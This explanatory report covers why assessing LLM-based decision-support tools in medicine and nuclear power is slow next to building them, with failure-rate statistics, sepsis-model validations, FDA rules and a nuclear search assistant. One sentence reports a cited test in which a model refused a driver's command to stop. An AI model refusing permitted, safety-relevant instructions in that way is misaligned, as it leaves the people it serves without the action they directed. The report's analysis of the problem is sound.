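# Why AI decision-support systems for safety-critical work are quicker to build than to assess

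## Decision-support systems, safety requirements and why building is the quick part

A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or advice for a decision the person still makes. Examples include a program that warns a doctor about a dangerous drug combination, a search tool that finds the right maintenance procedure for an engineer at a nuclear plant, and a display that suggests to an air traffic controller how to keep two aircraft apart. This work is safety-critical, meaning a wrong decision can kill or injure people or cause a major accident. Although the person decides, the software can contribute to the harm by recommending something harmful (an error of commission) or by failing to recommend something that was needed (an error of omission).

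Until recently, decision-support software was slow to build because specialists had to write its rules by hand or collect data for one narrow prediction. Large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to text, have removed most of that work. An LLM connected to a hospital's protocols or a plant's manuals can answer questions about them the same afternoon. Finding out whether the answers are safe enough to act on still takes months or years, and some systems go into use before anyone has found out. Other software has a similar lag. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) cites a joint finding by four US government bodies, including the National Security Agency, that investment in producing software has outpaced investment in understanding it for decades.

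### What engineers mean by safe enough

A safety requirement is a stated limit on how often, or under what conditions, a system may contribute to harm. For a hospital's drug assistant, the limit might be one wrong maximum dose per 1,000 dosing questions. In aviation and nuclear power, such limits come out of a long process, which *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, meaning everything the system interacts with, including people. They write down what the system should do. Then they carry out hazard analysis, looking for ways the system and its environment could together cause harm, such as an autopilot pitching the nose down without a command. They derive safety requirements from the hazards and check that these requirements remove or reduce every hazard. Next they specify how the system will work, build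 it and check the result against the requirements. Finally, they write a case for putting the system into service.

People outside the field often mix up the terms verification and validation. Verification checks that the finished system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that those requirements were the right ones. If a hospital requires its assistant to quote the maximum dose correctly from the protocol, verification establishes that it does. During validation, someone notices that the protocol's maximum is too high for a patient with failing kidneys and that no requirement covers such patients.

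Validation has a worse record than verification. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from failed verification; investigators have traced them all to requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard. Their example is the Boeing 737's automatic MCAS software, whose engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. But this record is from aircraft, where verification is slow, expensive and well understood, and there is no comparable record for LLMs.

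A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Many writers call it an "assurance case" when the argument also covers properties such as security. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states that "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions", so a claim has to specify which ones it covers. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) likewise limits its top-level claim to a system "operating within its defined scope".

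### How to build an assistant in a day

A well-established design for these tools is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first searches a document store and the model then answers from the passages found. Take a hospital with 2,000 pages of drug protocols. The builder's steps are these:

1. Split the documents. A program extracts the text and cuts it into passages of perhaps 200 words.
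2. Index the passages. One kind of index records which words occur where. Another uses an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Retrieve. A nurse types a question, and the system looks up the closest passages. A second small model, the reranker, often re-sorts them, and the system keeps the top five or eight.
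4. Write the prompt. The program pastes the passages and the question into one text, with an instruction to answer only from the passages and to name the one behind each statement.
5. Answer. The LLM writes a reply with citations, which the interface turns into links to the source pages.

Any of these steps can fail without an obvious sign. The split may separate a dosing table from its heading, or the search may return the adult protocol for a question about a child. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that the model in the one-pass design cannot search again, so it answers from whatever the first search returned. They also describe LLMs' known tendency to overlook relevant text in the middle of long inputs. A citation shows the nurse where to check but does not guarantee that the passage supports the sentence.

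In more elaborate versions, the model's output determines what to search for, whether the results are enough and when to stop. In a multi-agent system, several model instances with different roles pass work to one another before the user sees an answer, and errors can compound along the way. A simple system might have one instance that breaks the question into parts, another that searches, a third that drafts an answer, and a fourth that checks the draft against the passages and sends it back if they do not support it. In code, this can be the same LLM called with four different written instructions, plus a loop and a limit on the number of rounds.

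Hardly any of this requires original engineering. Embedding models and rerankers are free to download, index software is standard, and a hospital can rent the LLM by the call. Choosing and tuning the parts for a particular set of documents used to take skill, but AI agents (LLMs that write code, run it and revise it in a loop) can now do that too. *AutoRAGBench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do it, using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. One of its nine tasks is to answer yes/no/maybe questions over 273,518 biomedical abstracts. Each agent had six hours, one data-centre graphics processor and no starter code. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 56.1 points out of 100. The best-scoring human designs, chosen separately for each task, averaged 44.4. GPT-6.1 Sol's nine builds cost about $167 in model charges,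 or less than $20 a system.

Those scores compare the builds with one another. They do not measure the best accuracy available today, because the human designs ran in adapted form and small language models wrote all the final answers. How the agents spent their six hours is more interesting to an assessor. In the 36 builds by OpenAI models, testing and analysis took between 57% and 87% of the time, depending on the model, and writing code took under 10% for three of the four models.

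The agents could test that much because Zhang and colleagues had given them between 500 and 10,000 example questions per task, each with a reference answer so that a program can do the scoring. Few hospitals have even 500 questions about their own protocols with agreed answers. Scores on familiar questions can also mislead. Halfway through one build, a system scored 53.0 on 100 questions its agent had tested repeatedly and 35.0 on 100 it had not. That gap was extreme; the median across 27 builds was 2.3 points, and some of it may reflect easier questions. But a builder who looks only at the familiar set would not know whether the gap was small or large.

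### What an assessor needs

The assessor of the drug assistant first needs a definition of its use, covering who asks, about which patients, and which questions the assistant should refuse. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats advice outside the declared scope as a risk even when it is technically correct. Somebody at the hospital has to write this definition, because the LLM's maker built it for general use. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, describe the same problem in the car industry, where the deployer must assure a general-purpose model for one specific setting with little access to its internals and no control over its training. In their small test of four models on 30 spoken driving commands, one model refused an instruction to stop, which is a hazard in a car even though similar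 caution may be harmless in a chatbot.

The list of hazards has to be local for the same reason. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that hazards lie in the environment, and note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself. A hospital cannot learn from a model maker's general safety tests what happens when its night staff use the assistant on the children's ward.

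Then somebody has to set an acceptable failure rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the target for a computer from the target for the larger system around it. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met the familiar aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. How much risk people will tolerate is a social question that testing cannot settle.

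To measure the rate, the assessor needs a set of cases that matches the mix real users will produce, and a reference answer for each. Reference answers take a lot of work because experts have to write them, and experts disagree. Some evaluators use a language model instead of a human expert to grade the system's answers, but then somebody has to check the model's grading.

Finally, the assessor needs evidence about the person using the tool, which the builder's five steps don't produce. Interaction data record what people do with the advice, such as accepting, changing or ignoring it. The assessor can then use a process measure, which scores the quality of the decisions or notes, or an outcome measure, which counts what happened to people.

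In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) acknowledge that many people see traditional assurance as costly, slow and an obstacle to innovation, but they propose making it more rigorous.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the assessor has everything on that list and runs the assistant on $n$ cases. Each case either ends in a failure or does not, the cases are independent, and the true failure rate is $p$. The chance of seeing no failure at all is then

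$$(1-p)^n.$$

Say the run is clean. The usual convention is to rule out any value of $p$ that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary is where $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

So after $n$ trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The last column of the table assumes a team of experts can grade 100 answers a day.

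| Limit to demonstrate | Clean trials needed | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | about 8 years |

Testing a system against a limit of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

Even the less demanding limits in the table take a lot of work to test. If an expert spends ten minutes on each answer, 3,000 cases take 500 hours. If one answer fails, the test needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000. A system can also be well within its limit and still not pass. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 and the true rate is 1 in 3,000, a run of 3,000 cases has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. These figures are for failures of advice, and measuring rare harms to patients takes far larger samples.

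*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states the same difficulty as a theorem. Under a fixed rule for what counts as harm, if the true rate of harm is below a minimum that depends on the safety threshold and the number of trials the tester can run, finding zero harms is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the test prompts. A practical way around this is to use a stricter rule that also counts borderline answers, which gives a higher rate that the tester may be able to measure with those trials. But the tester then needs a separate argument to infer the rate of serious harm from the rate of borderline answers.

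### When the bound does not hold

The $3/n$ rule is only as good as its assumptions, and LLM-based advisers strain all of them.

The test cases must resemble real use. Suppose 1% of the questions to the drug assistant concern children, and it gets one in ten of those wrong and all the others right. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. If the assessor took the cases only from adult wards, neither 3,000 correct answers nor 300,000 would reveal the problem. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and that nobody knew how to use a figure from one environment to work out the figure for another.

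The trials must also be independent. A set of 100 questions, each reworded 30 times, is a good deal closer to 100 independent trials than to 3,000. An LLM can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so one correct answer is not enough to show that it handles a case reliably. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment on whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused harmful requests. A single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of requests, so testing each request once would have misclassified about one in 13.

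The system must also stay the same. The maker of the LLM may release a new version, a developer may edit the prompt, or the hospital may revise a protocol in the document store. Zhou notes that any of these can change the assistant's behaviour with no visible change in the host software's code. Repairs are changes too, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault of any size. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Strictly, every change resets $n$ to zero. An assessor can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but that argument needs its own support.

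### The older case against testing alone

None of this surprised people who worked on flight software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the ways around the problem and found that none worked. They took a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected time to the first failure of a system that just meets this requirement is about 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

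One workaround is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted this kind of model to six experimental programs. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

Another is redundancy. If three separately written versions of a program vote, and each fails once in a million runs, then two or more should fail together only about three times in a trillion, provided they fail independently. But showing that they do at such low rates takes as much testing as the original problem. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which failure rates were high enough to observe, and the assumption of independence was false. The experiment ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. One reason,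 according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. In a multi-agent adviser, four instances of one LLM share their training as well as the difficulty of the question, so agreement among them is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Slow systems need far fewer test cases, an exception in the NASA analysis that looks promising for decision support. A flight computer takes ten or more inputs a second, whereas an adviser might get a few questions a day. For a system with one input a day, Butler and Finelli's formula gives a test of only 1.32 years if each test case takes a tenth of a second. But they add that the tester must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. If each case takes ten minutes of expert grading instead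 of a tenth of a second, the test would take about 8,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini approached the question from the side of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for $t_0$ hours should give it a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

of surviving another $t$ hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50:50. To believe in a million hours after testing for a thousand, the observer must more or less have believed in a million at the outset. Other evidence can supply some of that prior belief, for instance a good development process or a record of similar products, but less than people hope. After ten successes in ten projects, the same reasoning gives the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance.

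IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, also includes an admission that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. The level of reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the money available for testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that others had credited them with hard numerical limits they never set. By 2011, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and they thought the doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up and the reference answers could be trusted. Much the same doubt remains for LLM-based advice.

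### What carries over to AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) try to identify which parts of this tradition apply to modern AI. They describe themselves as outsiders to AI research, and they draw on experience with critical systems rather than experiments on LLMs. Engineers do not know in detail how a learned model works in a given instance, so they cannot properly specify its workings or verify it against a specification. If the model is general-purpose, they do not know the environment either, and hazard analysis must be left to whoever builds the application. Engineers can then only test the model from the outside, using random tests, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby write that these methods "deliver very low confidence". Assessors need to know the system's failure rate in use, but they lack a theory for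 inferring it from a score on a set of questions.

Their main practical suggestion is to rely on a guard instead of the model. A guard is a component that checks the output while the system runs, and is simple enough for engineers to assure to a high standard. For the drug assistant, it could block any dose above an absolute maximum listed in a table. Guards work where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a dose limit. Checking whether the assistant has left out a test the patient needs is not easier than producing the answer, so guards miss most errors of omission.

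They also argue that a team needs different methods to reach critical reliability, because the gap is several orders of magnitude and doing everyday development more carefully would not close it.

### Looser targets, and a burden that moves to the person

Few advisory tools have to meet a requirement as strict as one failure in a billion hours, because a doctor or an engineer can catch an error before it causes harm. The tool may also be judged against people, who make mistakes themselves. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where humans fail often enough that a moderately dependable machine could lower the risk. By the table above, assessing a tool against such targets takes a few hundred or a few thousand graded cases, which is substantial work but feasible.

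The looser target has a price, which is easiest to see as a product:

$$\text{rate of harmful decisions} = \text{rate of wrong advice} \times \text{share of wrong advice the person acts on}.$$

Suppose the hospital can tolerate one harmful decision in 1,000. If nurses catch nine in ten of the assistant's wrong answers, the assistant can be wrong once in 100, and it takes 300 test cases without an error to support that rate, instead of 3,000. But the nurses' catch rate is now part of the safety case and needs evidence as good as the rest. If nurses catch only half of the wrong answers, the same software leads to one harmful decision in 200, five times the tolerable rate.

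The nurse may catch fewer of the assistant's errors than a generous figure would suggest. The argument about hard inputs applies to people too, since the nurse may well be unsure about the same question that misleads the assistant, and may have asked it for that reason. If the assistant omits something, the nurse has nothing on the screen to object to. Bloomfield and Rushby count drawing the system boundary around the equipment alone as a cause of failure in complex systems. They also point out that most guidance on human error concerns trained operators, while people adapt to a new tool and use it in ways nobody planned.

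Evaluators can at least measure the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that users notice. To estimate a rate near 90% to within five percentage points, they need to show real users about 140 wrong answers. If the system gives one wrong answer in 100, that many would take about 14,000 uses to occur naturally. Evaluators therefore have to plant wrong answers among correct ones in simulated cases, without telling staff which are which.

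## A sepsis alarm and the AI devices cleared without outcome trials

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outside researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in a hospital had sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell when a patient is developing it. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is above a threshold the hospital chooses.

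The maker, Epic Systems, already sold electronic health record software to hospitals, and it included the model in that software. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems were using the software, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The first version of the model, released in 2018, was far simpler than an LLM. It was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from the patient's record and converts the sum into a risk. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the data behind it came from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

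### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective study of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

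At a threshold within the range Epic suggested, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of them had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor is already treating the patient, so Wong, Otles and colleagues also counted how often the model flagged a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. They found 183 such cases, about one in 38 of the patients it flagged.

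Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also called the threshold relatively low, better suited to a rapid response team screening broadly than to ward staff, and pointed out that customers could see the full formula. The threshold affects the number of false alarms, but it cannot explain the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. The objection about tuning is stronger, but if the model's accuracy depends on local tuning, a hospital cannot rely on the maker's figure to predict its own.

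Other hospitals also had poor results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the first version and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

### Why the maker's figure did not carry over

Sepsis has no single definitive test, so anyone evaluating a sepsis model must first decide which patients had it. Epic used billing records. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that billing codes are unreliable because hospitals and departments bill differently. His team used a definition closer to that of US public health authorities. The two analyses therefore measured different things, and Singh did not think Epic had done its own wrongly.

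The timing of the prediction matters at least as much. Epic had set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work, and the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders antibiotics, the score jumps at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal definition at 4:00. The model would be credited with nearly two hours' warning under the formal definition, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the score rose. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received treatments or tests.

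University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. Patients with cancer or several conditions often look ill for reasons other than sepsis.

### The second version

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can refit it to its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic said, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The first multicentre validation by outsiders, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026, more than three years after the release. It followed 227,091 hospital encounters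 at four health systems, each of which had refitted the model.

The new version was clearly better. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found internally, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. It also stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. But the systems differed a good deal:

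| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The last column reflects local practice. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count, and some hospitals get one faster than others. The thresholds do not transfer between hospitals either. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

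Most alerts were still false, mainly because sepsis is rare. About 35 of 1,000 patients at Emory developed it. At the threshold in the table, the model flagged 21 of them and about 60 patients without sepsis.

How bad this is for staff depends on whether one counts whole stays or individual scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the new version both ways on the same 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals. The usual method takes one score per stay, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. That gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a given score within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts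 for each true one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method makes the model look better than it is. The method chooses which score to count based on when sepsis began, and it ignores earlier false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home quickly, which left less time for a false alarm. But the 0.62 came from hospitals that had not refitted the model, and it is probably not typical of those that have. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions, using a somewhat different method, and got 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window.

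Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend reducing the burden of alerts by silencing repeats for a while after each one. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert can silence a later true one.

Neither team measured whether fewer patients died. A trial that did would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

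$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients in each group. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the four health systems died in hospital. If an alarm cut that to 9%, a trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients with the alarm and as many without it. The four systems recorded 7,401 sepsis cases between them.

### Counting outcome trials for 1,357 devices

Such trials are rare across medical AI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) started with every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the devices' names together with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission". They also looked for papers linked to the trial registration numbers in the FDA's public device summaries.

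They found registered trials for 34 devices, or 2.5%. They call these trials prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, although their table lists four as retrospective. Twelve of the devices had a peer-reviewed publication. Three had a trial whose main endpoint was a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient benefit.

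The search probably missed some trials. An FDA summary describes the evidence at the time of clearance, so it often omits trials that began later. The researchers also could not open every summary, and manufacturers may hold unpublished studies. The count of three excludes trials that recorded deaths as a secondary measure. These figures cannot show whether AI devices are tested less than others, because there was no comparison group of devices without AI.

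A bigger reservation is that an outcome trial may be the wrong test for many imaging aids, and 1,059 of the devices, or 78%, are for radiology. Some software, for example, outlines the heart on a scan so that a radiologist need not draw it by hand. A slightly better outline would not show up in death rates, because survival depends on the disease, the diagnosis and the treatment. Comparing the software's outlines with those of several experts directly tests whether they are accurate. An outcome trial is more appropriate for a tool that influences who gets treated, because accurate advice may change nothing or come too late. Researchers have shown that such trials are feasible by running one with patient outcomes for an LLM-based assistant in Kenyan clinics.

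Abulibdeh and colleagues largely blame incentives for the shortage. Investors reward clearance, insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit, and the version tested in a trial may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose mandatory outcome trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance. By the formula above, a trial of that minimum size, with two groups of 1,000, could reliably detect only large effects, such as a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%, but not to 9%.

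### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* lists 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023, of which 668 took this route. Another 20 went through De Novo review, which is for new kinds of device and requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. Three went through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices. Six of the 691 reported a randomised trial.

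This is reasonable when a new product does the same job as an old one in much the same way, since repeating a full trial would add little. But the FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparison too, and Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that gaps in the evidence then pass from one generation of devices to the next. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 22.8% of the devices had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate. Most of the rest had a retrospective analysis.

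### Software the FDA does not treat as a device

Some decision-support software needs no clearance at all, because US law does not count it as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
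3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

A program that warns of drug interactions can meet all four. An assistant that answers nurses' questions from hospital protocols and shows its sources might also meet them. It is also unclear whether OpenEvidence, an AI search tool widely used by doctors, does. A sepsis alarm probably does not qualify. The FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because the user is unlikely to have time to check the advice. It cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which can lead them to take wrong actions or fail to take necessary ones.

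The FDA loosened this guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued the current version on 29 January. The main change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can benefit from this change, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the previous version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it went beyond the law and held back innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made the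 January changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size.

The condition about independent review is the weak point, because it concerns what the maker intends the professional to be able to do. The FDA recommends that makers describe their data, methods and validation results, and says that some may need usability testing. But a tool can meet the condition even if no one has measured how often doctors or nurses catch its wrong answers.

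### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act will add requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm CMS, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The last of the Act's rules were originally due by August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies that assess compliance. Existing EU law on medical devices applies in the meantime.

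The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which is used in deciding whether an AI system is high-risk. The term now excludes, among others, systems intended only for user assistance or performance optimisation. As in the United States, how a system is regulated depends heavily on the purpose its maker declares.

### Monitoring after launch

Recalls give some idea of what goes wrong once devices are in use. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 cleared AI devices in which 6% had a recall, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. They acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not prove that oversight is poor. Manufacturers must also report adverse events to the FDA. But recalls and reports both depend on somebody noticing a problem and connecting it to the software, and staff may have no reason to think of a sepsis alarm when it stays silent.

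Hospitals can check a tool against their own records, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that many install sepsis models without doing so. Once an alarm is in use, it also changes those records. Their definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, so if an alert prompts those orders, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. If early treatment prevents organ failure, however, the patient never meets the definition, and a useful alert counts as a false one.

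Sepsis rates at the four health systems stayed close to their historical levels after the new version went live, which suggests the alerts did not greatly change who counted as a case. But Wong, Currey and colleagues say there is no standard solution to the problem of alerts changing who counts as a case. Running a model silently, so that staff cannot see its scores, avoids this problem, and the Massachusetts hospitals did so before switching their alerts on. The four health systems could not test both versions that way because they already depended on the alarm to care for patients.

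## A document assistant at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant

Diablo Canyon, California's only operating nuclear plant, holds about 2 billion pages of records. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president there, estimates that staff spend around 15,000 hours a year searching for documents. Since late 2024 the plant has been introducing an AI search tool called Neutron Enterprise. It finds and summarises documents, which is a more modest job than a sepsis alarm's, and it has no connection to the reactor controls. An assessor would still want to know how often it leads an engineer to the wrong document or misses the right one. The main public evidence on that is two figures from September 2024.

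### From search model to fleetwide release

Atomic Canyon, a start-up founded in 2023, makes the assistant. Around January 2024 it began downloading the public archive of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which contains roughly 53 million pages. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, the company had found that commercial AI models handled nuclear jargon poorly, so it trained its own embedding models on the archive, using 20,000 processor hours on the laboratory's supercomputer. Atomic Canyon (2024) announced the first results on 26 September and said development had taken six months.

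The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced the installation that November. World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) described it as reportedly the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant, and listed RAG and text recognition for scanned pages among its features. The rollout was gradual. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reported that the first users could search only public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports, with summaries, in the third quarter of that year.

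In September 2025, Atomic Canyon agreed with Idaho National Laboratory (INL), another government laboratory, to write a benchmark suite for RAG and LLMs in nuclear work. In August 2026, the company released a related product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), to the whole US fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* says that the release followed a six-month pilot. One of NIVA's two assistants answers questions from regulations and industry guidance, and the other searches records of past events at plants. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* says that three industry organisations helped to develop and validate NIVA, but the launch announcements gave no test results.

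US nuclear plants have adopted AI tools quickly. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* report that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and most had accepted.

### What the 98% figure measures

Atomic Canyon reported that its model returned the correct result among the top ten about 98% of the time, and among the top five about 93%. This measure is a hit rate:

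$$\text{hit rate at } k = \frac{\text{test queries with the correct result in the top } k}{\text{all test queries}}$$

The test queries were based on what real users had asked, which is a strength, but the release did not give the number of queries. A score of 98 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 93% to over 99%, whereas 980 out of 1,000 would narrow that range to between 97% and 99%. The release also did not report how well an ordinary keyword search did on the same queries.

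Whether the right document is ranked fourth or ninth hardly matters to an engineer scanning a list of titles, but it matters more in RAG. If the LLM receives only the top five documents, it answers without the correct one for about seven queries in 100.

The figure also predates the tool's use at the plant. Atomic Canyon had trained the model on public NRC documents, and neither company appears to have published a hit rate for Diablo Canyon's own records. Those records raise at least three problems that a hit rate may not reflect.

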